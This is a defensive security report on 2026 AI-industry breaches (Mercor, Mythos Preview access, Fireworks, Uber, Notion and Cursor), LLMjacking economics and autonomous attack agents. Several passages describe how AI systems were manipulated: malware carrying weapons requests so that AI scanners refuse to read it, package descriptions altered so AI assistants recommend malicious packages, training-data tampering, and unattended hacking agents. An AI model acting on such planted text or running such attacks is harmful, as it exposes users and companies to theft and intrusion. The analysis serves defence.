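Leaked information can also help intruders find a model to use. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a private online group had done this with Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic had made available only to selected companies. The group combined leaked information about Anthropic's practices with one member's access as a contractor. In October, intruders at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, obtained data belonging to its customers Uber, Notion and Cursor. The intruders used stolen credentials, some of which they found in stored data.

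### What Mercor lost

The first case began at Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM compromise of March 2026. Mercor said it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were examining it, but didn't answer specific questions about what hackers claimed to have taken.

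Those claims came from Lapsus$, an extortion gang that said it had up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The gang published samples that appeared to contain Slack messages, tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. According to Nolan, it wasn't clear how the gang had obtained them. Researchers at Wiz believed that TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, had begun working with Lapsus$. That would explain how credentials stolen by TeamPCP led to Lapsus$ holding the data, but Mercor had not confirmed it.

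The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks the total down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. These add up to about 4.15 terabytes, which matches the gang's figure, but this is weak confirmation because the breakdown comes from the hackers' own claims and from court filings that may repeat them. One of those filings, a class action complaint of 1 April over the exposure of more than 40,000 people, dates the LiteLLM attack to 27 March, three days after the malicious releases appeared.

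Mercor's customers worried that its files may have revealed how AI companies select training data, how they want it labelled, and what they are trying to teach their models. Mercor worked for several competitors at once, so a single breach could expose all of them.

The Next Web, citing Wired, reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects with Mercor running. Anthropic had not commented publicly on its own exposure by 4 April. Meta's pause kept new material away from Mercor, but it couldn't recover anything already copied. It also isn't evidence that Meta's methods had leaked, since a cautious company might stop work before it knew whether they had.

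### How the group found Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it considered the model powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. Mozilla, for example, had used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. About 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, received access so they could strengthen their security before a wider release.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, summarises Bloomberg's report that a handful of people in a private Discord channel reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it. The group used the access of one member, a third-party contractor for Anthropic, and guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor.

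On this account, the group needed both the contractor's access and the information from Mercor. The access let them into an environment that a supplier ran for its work with Anthropic, but they apparently didn't have the model's address, since they had to guess it. The information from Mercor helped them work out the address but could not have let them in. In the fraud team's example, a leaked naming convention cut 2,400 possible addresses to ten. Neither Quiroz-Gutierrez nor The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports how many guesses the group made, so it isn't clear how much work the leak saved.

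The need to guess the model's address suggests that the environment checked whether someone was an approved contractor, then let them use any model whose address they knew. If so, it lacked a separate permission for each model, which would have blocked access even after a correct guess.

Another explanation is that the contractor had permission to use Mythos Preview for work and shared that access with friends. Requiring separate permission for each model would not have prevented that. Anthropic or its supplier would have had to tie the login to the contractor's device, or notice that several people were using one account. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models. This fits either explanation, because one missing check might have exposed them all, or the contractor's job might have been to test new models.

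The steps from Mercor to the model involved different combinations of knowledge and permission. The controls in the last column are inferred from the published accounts.

| Step | What the intruders knew | What their access permitted | Control that might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's malicious release affects Mercor | Probably nothing about Mercor | Reading credentials on an infected machine | Fixing the LiteLLM version in advance |
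| Someone copies Mercor's files | Unknown | Reading messages, tickets and code, if the samples are genuine | Revoking the stolen credentials before anyone used them |
| The group guesses the model's location | Anthropic's past practices | Nothing without the contractor's access | A random address, for as long as it stayed secret |
| The group opens the model | The location | Entering the supplier's environment as the contractor | Permission for each model, or a login tied to the contractor's device |
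| The group keeps using the model | How to reach it again | Sending the model requests | An alert for unusual use of the contractor's account |

The second row is the least certain, because Mercor had not said how its files got out. If Lapsus$ got in without the credentials stolen through LiteLLM, revoking them would have made no difference.

### What Anthropic confirmed

The group used Mythos Preview continuously and still had access when Bloomberg published its report. According to The Decoder, they built simple websites to test the model and did not use it for cyberattacks. Anyone with the usage logs could check this, but the public account of the group's activity comes from Bloomberg's reporting.

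Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". At that point, there was no indication that the group had gone beyond the vendor's environment or compromised Anthropic's own systems. But the restricted model was available in the vendor's environment, so someone who only wanted to use it had no reason to go further.

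Anthropic's statement confirms an investigation and identifies where the access was thought to have occurred, but it doesn't mention Mercor. The claim that leaked knowledge led the group to the model therefore rests only on Bloomberg's reporting. It is plausible, since the group reached the model on the first day and had little time to search. Its members may also have been expecting the model, because Fortune had already reported its existence after an earlier leak.

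David Lindner, the chief information security officer of the company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". The 40 companies probably gave thousands of people access, he argued, and each addition to the list made a leak more likely. Suppose 2,000 people had access, and each independently had a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak would be

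1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a small risk for each person can add up to a large one for the model. The argument doesn't explain this incident very well, because according to Bloomberg the group got in through a contractor for Anthropic, and a shorter list of partner companies might not have kept it out. Lindner also inferred that if a Discord group could breach the model, China must already have done so, but he offered no evidence beyond the comparison.

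### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

Fireworks gives developers access to openly available AI models and helps companies train their own versions. It has more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without authorisation.

*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises Fireworks's bulletins. The intruder used internal credentials to reach environment variables for evaluation jobs, which customers run to test how well a model performs. The variables held API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. The intruder could therefore go from one set of credentials to many others without learning much about each customer's pipeline. As of mid-November, Fireworks had not said how the intruder got the internal credentials, so it isn't possible to name the control that would have stopped the intrusion at the start. Giving each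 internal credential access to fewer customers' secrets would have limited what the intrusion exposed.

Fireworks' first bulletin reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or live requests. A month later, the company reported that an investigation by the security firm Palo Alto Networks had found much broader access. The intruder had obtained account and billing information. For a limited set of accounts, the intruder had also reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. A customer who relied on the first bulletin might have replaced its keys without moving its datasets.

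*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, has the fullest list of the exposed data, including the names, descriptions and creation dates of customers' resources on the platform. An outsider can use this kind of information to work out a company's naming convention, although it seems less sensitive than passwords and unfinished models.

The second intrusion began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. On 24 October, the intruder reached those machines through the provider and ran an unauthorised job on them, which exposed more customer data. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes the company's account. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

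Replacing the credentials stolen earlier in October could not have prevented this if the intruder came in only through the provider. Keeping customer data off development machines, or at least out of reach of jobs started there, would have reduced the harm. Fireworks later moved some of its training work to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection. According to 杨, Fireworks detected the intrusion on 24 October and saw no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October.

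Fireworks linked the early October intrusion to a financially motivated group involved in LLMjacking. According to Bloomberg, it didn't say who was responsible for the intrusion through the cloud provider. David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the incidents at Uber, Notion and Cursor. Each company traced its incident to Fireworks, but they may have lost data at different times or to different people.

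### Uber's driver's licences

Uber had created a cloud storage environment for Fireworks to use in its work. Attackers used credentials stolen from Fireworks to enter it and took information from images of driver's licences, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026). The information covered 149,346 people in the United States and included names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers.

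Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) gives a much lower minimum of 7,870 people because it counts people in only three states. Lilly's *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (2026) also gives the higher figure. In a notice posted in California, Uber attributed the theft to compromised credentials at a service provider (Claims Journal, *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach*, 2026). Uber confirmed that the provider was Fireworks, according to Bureau of AI.

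The attackers only had to know that the credentials worked on Uber's storage, because once inside they could see what it held. Uber said the credentials did not open any of its other systems. Separating the provider's storage from the rest of Uber therefore limited the damage, but did not protect the licence images stored there.

A faster warning might have prevented the theft. According to David, who cites Uber's notice to Iowa's attorney general, the attackers used the credentials on 7 October, one day after Fireworks discovered the misuse and began containing it. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection that day. If Fireworks had warned Uber on 6 October and Uber had responded the same day, the credentials might have stopped working before the attackers used them. But Fireworks may not have known that day which customers' credentials the intruder had.

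Uber said its security systems raised no alert because the attackers used valid credentials. A rule that accepted those credentials only from Fireworks' machines might have stopped a login from elsewhere, but it would not have stopped an attacker already working from inside Fireworks, as someone was on 24 October. Uber's public account doesn't establish where the login came from.

The accounts also differ on whose storage it was. Bureau of AI describes Uber's account with the provider, while CyberSec24 and David describe an environment that Uber had built for the provider. The second description seems likely, given David's use of the notice. If it is right, Uber could have limited the access itself, since the owner can usually decide which credentials the storage accepts and how long files stay there.

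Uber did not determine until 13 October that the attackers had accessed its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026). It filed notices with state attorneys general on 10 November, 34 days after the access. Uber said it had found no misuse of the data by then and offered affected drivers free credit monitoring. But drivers can't easily change their date of birth or home address, so the data could still be used for fraud later.

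### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion, which makes software for documents and team projects, served some of the models in its product through Fireworks. It also sent transcripts of customers' AI chats to Fireworks for classification, to support Insights, a feature that showed customers how their staff used Notion's AI.

Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes what it learned over eight days.

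| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders accessed a small set of data. Notion finds only artificial test data in it. |
| 3 November | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks. |
| 4 November | Notion deletes all its data held by Fireworks. |
| 6 November | Fireworks warns that intruders may have accessed customer data. |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms which data the intruders reached. |
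| 9 November | Notion contacts the affected customers. |

Notion disconnected and deleted its data as a precaution while it still believed that no customer data was involved, but copies had already been taken. It depended on Fireworks to find out what had leaked. Four days after the first warning, Notion learned that customer data might be involved, and it found the chat transcripts only in the dataset that Fireworks gave it on 8 November.

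The incident affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the shared areas where customers keep their documents. For the vast majority of those workspaces, the transcripts weren't labeled with their author or workspace. This limited what a reader could learn, but any names of people or companies typed into the chat were still visible. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or API keys they had pasted into its AI during the incident.

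Notion didn't report that anyone had used such a credential. An intruder would have had read-only access to the transcripts, but any working password in them could have given access to another company's systems. Notion had mostly removed the writers' names, which doesn't protect against this. Removing passwords before sending the chats to Fireworks would have prevented it.

According to 杨, Fireworks by default keeps no data from live requests to models, and it reported no evidence that intruders had seen customers' prompts or the models' answers. This default seems not to have covered Notion's transcripts, probably because the classification jobs worked on stored data. A customer could easily have read "zero data retention" as a promise about everything it sent to Fireworks.

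### From Cursor's training data to its extension marketplace

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, had the longest chain of consequences. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the incident to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. An attacker obtained the key and copied data from a storage bucket that the two companies used for sharing.

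The key was read-only. The bucket held coding agent traces, which record what a user asked the agent and what the agent did. Most dated from 2025, and all came from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode. Cursor had permission to use the traces to train models. A small number still contained credentials that Cursor should have removed.

Starting with those credentials, the attacker got into some of the online business tools that Cursor used. Cursor doesn't explain why credentials in coding records opened its own tools. Its employees may have used the editor and left company credentials in their sessions. At least some of the credentials still worked in October 2026. If they came from the older records, they had stayed valid for at least ten months after the agent recorded them, and an expiry date would have made them useless by then.

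The tools gave the attacker access to archived source code, customer support messages and some credentials that customers had sent to Cursor's support team. The attacker then used another stolen credential to change files in Cursor's extension marketplace, where users get additions to the editor. On 29 October, the attacker replaced a copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension with a malicious one.

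| Step | What the attacker knew | What the credentials permitted | Control that might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the shared records | Where the Fireworks key worked | Reading one storage bucket | Accepting the key only from Fireworks' machines |
| Opening Cursor's business tools | Whatever the records contained | Reading data in some of the tools | Removing credentials from the records, or letting them expire |
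| Finding more credentials | More with each tool | Reading archived code and support messages | Searching internal data for credentials and revoking them |
| Replacing the extension | Enough to find the marketplace's stored files | Changing those files | Comparing each stored extension with its publisher's original |

Cursor gave Fireworks a read-only key, but its holder eventually changed software that other people installed. In the reach graph, the key opened only one asset directly, and its holder reached the others through credentials that Cursor had left in its data.

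Cursor's *Security notice* states that the malicious extension was available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time. At most 5,000 users requested it. The extension sent details of the user's computer to the attacker and tried to install a backdoor so the attacker could log in later. The attacker could not have logged in to most computers, partly because the code contained errors and partly because it needed administrator rights. Cursor still warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough.

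Cursor identified one malicious version in its first notice, on the day of the attack, and said it had no evidence that others were affected. In the November update, it listed two malicious versions. Like Fireworks' first bulletin, the early notice provided useful information quickly but understated what had happened.

Cursor releases its editor from a separate code-hosting system, which the attacker never accessed, and the keys used to sign official releases did not leak. The attacker could therefore alter a copy of someone else's extension but not the editor itself. Open VSX, the public source from which Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions, never contained the malicious copy, so comparing the marketplace's copy with the one there might have revealed the change before many users installed it.

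The exposed records that led to the intrusions included traces from fewer than 0.05% of users and API credentials from fewer than 0.01% of customers. These percentages count only customers who lost data directly, but a single working credential could have been enough to give the attacker access to a business tool. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November and blocked the attempt.

### Knowledge and stored credentials compared

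The Discord group had permission to enter the right environment but did not know where the model was. If Bloomberg's account is correct, leaked information was decisive because it let the group use ordinary contractor access to reach a restricted model. The attacker who reached Cursor seems to have needed no such information beforehand. Each system contained credentials for another, and the attacker could learn what they opened by trying them.

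A fix for one case might therefore have done little for the other. A random address for Mythos Preview would have made the leaked practices much less useful, but it wouldn't have protected a bucket whose key the attacker already had. Removing credentials from Cursor's records would probably have ended that attack after the first theft, but it would have made no difference at Uber, where the licence images were the valuable data.

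The two cases partly overlap. The Mythos case may also have begun with stolen credentials, taken from Mercor, and the Fireworks intruders obtained customers' resource names and descriptions, which they or a buyer could use later. Even after replacing every stolen key, a company may still have to consider what outsiders could infer from its exposed names about systems it hasn't built yet.

The evidence for the Fireworks case is much stronger. Uber, Notion and Cursor each described their own losses and traced them to Fireworks, though all three had an interest in blaming a supplier. Notion wrote that the incident "was not a breach of our systems", while Cursor acknowledged that it involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". Cursor's description is more useful to a defender, because a customer can't secure its supplier's machines but can decide what data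 to send there, which credentials to leave there, and how long the supplier's key will work.

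## What intruders take or alter, and how fast

The credentials stolen from Fireworks let intruders copy files at Uber and Notion and alter software at Cursor. Fireworks linked one of the intrusions it suffered to a group involved in LLMjacking, which makes money from the victim's paid access to language models. Intruders need different permissions for each of these activities, and victims discover them in different ways.

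| Outcome | Permission the intruder needs | How the victim usually finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Use of paid computing | Sending requests to a model, or starting machines | A jump in usage or in the bill |
| Theft of models, data or prompts | Reading files or network traffic | A ransom demand, an offer for sale, or a warning from outside |
| Alteration of data, models or software | Writing to storage, a registry or the deployment system | Odd behaviour, or a comparison with a clean copy |

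Hardly anyone would steal access to the fraud model, because it only scores card purchases. The fraud team's training cluster is more attractive, since its machines can run any model. Access to a general-purpose language model is the easiest to sell because almost anyone can use one.

### The economics of LLMjacking

The best recent figures come from *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 2 November with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It draws on break-ins Mandiant handled during the year. Its main findings, quoted in Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026), are that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached a total of $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the access. The victims were in financial services, retail, technology and transportation,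 as Greig notes, and in North America, South America and Asia Pacific.

In one incident, a criminal service sold unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month while a victim company received almost $1 million in charges, according to Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. An honest reseller with the same costs would need about

$1,000,000 / $60 ≈ 16,700

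monthly subscriptions to break even. The thief makes money from the first few, because someone else pays for the models. With 500 subscribers, the service would take in only $30,000 a month. A victim's loss can therefore be many times what the thief earns, and a low price on the black market doesn't mean that the damage is small.

The trade has also split between groups that break in and steal credentials and groups that run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool stolen keys and resell access to the models. For the buyer, a mixer works much like the gateways that companies use to manage their own keys. Pooling presumably keeps the service running when a victim revokes one key, because the mixer can send requests through another.

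Google expects criminals to come to prefer LLMjacking over cryptojacking, the older practice of using stolen computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Cryptojacking tends to run up costs gradually, but in one LLMjacking case, attackers made more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, or over 17 a second. At $100,000 a day, charges grow by about $4,200 an hour, so a company that checks its bill every morning could lose tens of thousands of dollars overnight.

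An intruder with an API key for a model provider needs no other permission to use its models. A broader cloud credential can be much more expensive for the victim, because it may let the intruder turn on services that the company has never used. Sugue reports that this happened in several of the incidents. A company that doesn't use language models can therefore still be billed for them, and it may have no alert set for that service. Red Sky Alliance describes a case, investigated by the security company Fortinet, in which an intruder used a leaked long-lived key with administrator permissions to create a user account and subscribe to models.

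One attacker in Google's report created and deleted short-lived service accounts while watching the cloud provider's billing page to see how much the victim was being charged. The report calls this "burn and rotate". Shutting down one suspicious account at a time will always be too late, because the attacker has already moved to another. But the method requires permission to create service accounts, which the fraud team's training job, for example, would never need.

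Some intruders want a victim's computing power. In April 2026, an attacker entered a company's cloud environment through an exposed GitHub token and started machines with graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the attacker also turned on AI services and tried to raise the account's limits on these processors. Google suspects an alleged China-linked espionage group, UNC6508, of running openly available models in cloud environments it had broken into. Doing so would keep the group's prompts away from commercial providers, which monitor for misuse, and that privacy may matter more to spies than the free computing.

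The crime is fairly new. In May 2024, the security company Sysdig described an attacker who stole cloud credentials from a server with outdated software and tried to use ten hosted language-model services. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day if nobody stopped it, according to Malware News' *LLMjacking*. We can't tell how much the crime has grown by comparing that figure with Google's $100,000, because Sysdig's is a projection and Google's is what victims were actually charged.

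Other evidence does suggest growth. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, describes a marketplace that sold hijacked access through Telegram and Discord by early 2026. Mitchell reports that the average black-market price of stolen AI accounts more than doubled during the year. Higher prices usually mean demand has grown faster than supply, although some of the increase may reflect more expensive subscriptions.

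Google's cost figures probably describe unusually bad cases. Companies call in Mandiant when they have a serious problem, and Google published only the highest charges, without an average or a count of incidents. Someone who uses a stolen key sparingly may cost the victim a few dollars a day and stay hidden among thousands of legitimate requests.

### Stolen models and extortion

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* (8 September 2026) covers attacks from the second quarter of the year. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) summarises several of the report's extortion cases, in which North American and European technology, healthcare and media companies lost code, prompts and their own models. One group stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to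 publish both unless it was paid.

Another victim made AI software for generating media. Mitchell reports that the attackers copied its source code, prompts, model scripts, secrets and skills (saved instructions that AI agents reuse). They then used the material to demand money. The secrets may have been the most urgent loss, because they could have given the attackers access to other systems while the company was still deciding how to respond.

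Backups don't help against this kind of extortion. The healthcare organisation presumably still had its model and research, but it could no longer keep them secret. A competitor could use a published model without paying to develop it, and publishing unfinished drug research can make a later patent harder to get. Paying the group wouldn't restore secrecy, since the victim couldn't verify that the thieves had deleted their copies.

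Neither SiliconANGLE nor Mitchell names the victims, reports whether they paid, or explains how the attackers got in. The cases show that criminals steal models and use them for extortion, but not that one ordinary credential was enough to reach them. IBM's tests on SageMaker are better evidence on that point, since copying a registered model there took only read permissions.

An attacker can also copy much of what a model does without reading its file, through model extraction, also known as distillation. According to Mitchell, Google regularly faces coordinated extraction campaigns, some of which used more than 100 million prompts. The attackers hid their identity with proxy systems, fraudulent accounts and compromised credentials. Someone who uses a stolen API key at the victim's expense can therefore also keep the answers as training data.

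In February, Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) attributed frequent extraction attempts to private companies around the world. Google had not yet seen state-linked hacking groups directly attack the most advanced models. The thefts it reported in September were mostly of company-specific models and research, which are easier to use for extortion because their owners have the most to lose.

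### Prompts copied in transit

Theft can go unnoticed for months. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing planted links and credentials, then watched for anyone using them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been copying data inside three companies that run models for others. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the companies knew until the researchers told them.

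In the largest breach, Dragos had planted a couple of hundred cloud keys and sent each one in a single request to one provider, so any use of a key showed where it had leaked. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before a model could process them, so the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived, and a promise not to store prompts gave no protection.

The thief tested some of the keys within hours of the theft and tried to create new ones to keep access, but the theft took months to discover. Dragos concluded that the attackers had almost certainly copied real customers' prompts along with the planted ones. That inference is reasonable because both went through the same systems and an attacker had no obvious way to separate them.

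Dragos found sellers on an AI marketplace who collected data without breaking in. They offered models at the lowest prices and recorded the requests they received. One seller took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many providers, removed the three breached companies from its platform and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

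### What write access makes possible

An intruder who can change the fraud model's training data could teach the next version to approve certain fraudulent purchases by marking similar ones as undisputed. The model's decisions don't change until the company retrains it, which may be weeks later. The false labels stay in the data even after the company revokes the credential, and they may affect every model trained on that data.

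An intruder with write access to the model registry can work faster. The intruder could replace the model's file, as Hawkins did in tests on SageMaker, or mark an old version for production. An old version might miss a kind of fraud the team has since learned to recognise. Its file would be genuine, so a check only for altered files would not detect the switch. Someone who checked the registry's history would see the change, provided the intruder can't edit that history.

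With a deployment key, the intruder could alter the software around the model without changing the model itself, for example by making the payment application treat every score below 99 as safe. The model would still perform well in the team's own tests. In production, the company would see more missed fraud, and the team would probably first suspect that thieves had changed their habits, because fraud detection often loses accuracy gradually, usually for innocent reasons.

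Public evidence for these attacks varies a great deal with what the attacker altered.

| What changed | Evidence from real incidents | Evidence from demonstrations and authorised tests |
|---|---|---|
| Software packages and developer tools | Strong: LiteLLM, TanStack and Cursor's extension marketplace | Not needed to establish the risk |
| Files and package descriptions that AI assistants read | Google's reports on TeamPCP | Not needed to establish the risk |
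| Training data or training runs | Microsoft's Tay chatbot and an intern at ByteDance, neither involving a stolen credential | IBM's X-Force demonstrations with valid credentials |
| Files in a model registry | Not reported at Mercor, Mistral, Fireworks or Cursor | Hawkins's tests on SageMaker and Azure |

The evidence is strongest for software. SiliconANGLE reports that TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, has since published altered copies of programs that connect AI assistants to other tools, and added malicious code to GitHub repositories that coding assistants download. The group has also changed package descriptions so that AI assistants would recommend malicious packages to developers, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

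Some of the group's malware contained requests about biological and nuclear weapons. Google thinks these were meant to make AI security scanners refuse to read the file and so miss the malicious code below. All of these changes affect a model's input at run time and leave its parameters unchanged, so removing the file also removes the influence.

Real attacks on training are harder to find, and the two best-known cases didn't involve stolen credentials. In 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse by sending it abusive messages, using only the access Microsoft gave everyone. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists the incident as a case of poisoning. In October 2024, the Chinese technology company ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. The company said the interference had not affected its commercial products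 and that reports of the damage were exaggerated.

The intern already had an account, so the case is evidence that someone with limited inside access can sabotage training. We can infer that a thief with the intern's login could probably have done as much, because the thief would have been using the same account. IBM's team did carry out attacks with valid credentials, but in laboratories and with its clients' permission.

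Attackers may rarely tamper with models because tampering earns them little. They can sell stolen computing the same day or demand money for stolen research, but an altered fraud-detection model is valuable only to someone who then commits fraud. The attackers who could change software at LiteLLM and Cursor used that access to try to break into more computers. This fits a preference for quick profit, although a foreign government or an angry employee would have different aims and more reason to hide the change.

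Victims may also fail to notice tampering or choose not to report it. Uber filed notices with state attorneys general because personal data had leaked. The laws that required those notices generally don't require a company to disclose that an intruder changed a model if no personal data was taken. The short list of public cases could therefore mean that tampering is rare or that it goes unnoticed or unreported, so it doesn't give a good estimate of how often tampering happens.

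### Thousands of credentials in six hours

Automation has shortened the time between a first break-in and harm to others. In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it to attack others. According to Google's September report, the attacker planned, built and ran the campaign with an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions for AI agents. The campaign collected thousands of third-party credentials in less than six hours.

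Without an operator, the agents managed the scanning, fixed errors and switched between internet addresses. Their traffic came from the victim's own cloud account, so to other companies it looked like that of a legitimate business. CyberInsider notes that Google's researchers were impressed by how quickly and independently the agents combined hacking techniques, though the researchers saw nothing new in the techniques themselves.

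Six hours is short compared with how long companies can take to respond. Fireworks told Uber about the stolen credentials three days after discovering the misuse, which is long enough for 12 six-hour campaigns. However, the six hours probably don't include the attacker's original break-in, so the whole operation may have taken longer.

A large collection of stolen credentials is of little use until someone finds out which ones work. CyberInsider reports that Google also found a server running a system called "Recon", which could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. Revoking a key a week after a leak may once have been quick enough if the thief had to try thousands of keys by hand, but it is much riskier when a program can test them all.

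### From assisted to unattended attacks

According to SiliconANGLE, Google said in the September report that it had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. CyberInsider gives a narrower version, that Google had not seen attackers run systems that find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) on their own from start to finish.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, without a person directing each step. This doesn't contradict either version of Google's account, which described only what criminals and spies had deployed. As of September, Google had not yet caught an attacker using AI agents that way.

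Ten weeks later, on 16 November, the next edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an operation by Russian-speaking hackers that Google's analysts believe was the first cyberattack run entirely by AI. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system, which Google named "exploit_agent", compares widely used software before and after a patch, works out which flaw the patch fixed, then writes and launches an attack. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

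This makes the September statement, as SiliconANGLE reported it, out of date. The narrower version may still hold, because exploit_agent worked from published patches and so attacked flaws the makers already knew about. A person also had to set up the system, and one of its files included instructions on where to enter keys for the language models. After that, according to Google, no human took part in any stage of the intrusion.

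The attack didn't need leaked documents or stolen credentials to get started, so a company can't prevent one like it just by protecting its secrets. But such systems need a lot of computing power, which stolen credentials can provide for free, as they did in the React2Keys campaign. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Sugue's publication that protecting model access would also protect others from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

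Less skilled attackers can get similar tools ready-made. In *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, Markovic (2026) reports that the FBI issued an alert on 13 November about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to test a system's security by attacking it. Attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors.

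Google says these tools "trade stealth for velocity", because they leave traces in traffic and code that make them easier to catch. They also fail often. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared within days, but most didn't work. Google expects the tools to become harder to detect and more capable.

An automated tool can be just as useful to someone who already has a way in. One of the thieves in Dragos's study began using ARTEX on 1 November solely to check whether the keys they had stolen still worked.

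## Limiting what a stolen credential can do

A company can limit the damage from a stolen credential by restricting how long it works, what it gives access to, where it works from and how much money someone can spend with it. Setting these limits in advance matters because an automated tool may test a stolen key before the company knows about the theft.

According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), attackers got in through identity weaknesses, such as phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers, in 83% of the cloud incidents that Mandiant investigated in the second half of 2025. On Google's own cloud, weak or missing credentials accounted for 27.2% of observed break-ins in that period, down from 47.1% in the first half of the year, and attacks on faulty software overtook them. The two figures are compatible because the first covers many cloud providers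 and a broader set of weaknesses. Intruders who get in through faulty software often look for credentials next, as in the React2Keys campaign, so limiting what a credential can do helps against them too.

### What a stolen key can cost

The cost of a stolen key for paid computing is roughly

charges per hour × hours the key works.

Suppose a company takes six days to notice that a permanent key has been stolen and another day to revoke it. If the thief spends $100,000 a day, the company loses $700,000. A spending limit of $2,000 a day would reduce that to $14,000. If the thief had stolen a token that expires after an hour, the loss would be at most $100,000 / 24, or about $4,200, even without the spending limit.

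Charges can grow much faster than $100,000 a day. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the thief who made more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs. That is roughly $125,000 an hour, or 30 times the rate in the example.

| What the thief holds | Loss at $100,000 a day | Loss at $125,000 an hour |
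|---|---|---|
| Permanent key, 168 hours | $700,000 | $21 million |
| Same key, $2,000 daily limit that works at once | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Same key, daily limit that works ten minutes late | About $19,000 | About $160,000 |
| One-hour token | About $4,200 | $125,000 |

The $21 million figure is unrealistic because someone would probably notice the bill or the provider would cut off the account. The other figures in that column are more useful. At the faster rate, a one-hour token alone gives poor protection, and a short delay in enforcing the spending limit costs more than the limit itself. A one-hour token with a $2,000 limit is better than either alone, since the thief has only one chance to exceed the limit.

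Some thefts may last longer than six days. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time an intruder stayed undetected rose from 11 to 14 days. At $100,000 a day, 14 days would cost $1.4 million. But Mandiant attributes the rise largely to spies and to North Koreans who take jobs under false identities. Both have reasons to stay hidden, while a thief who runs up a huge bill is easier to notice.

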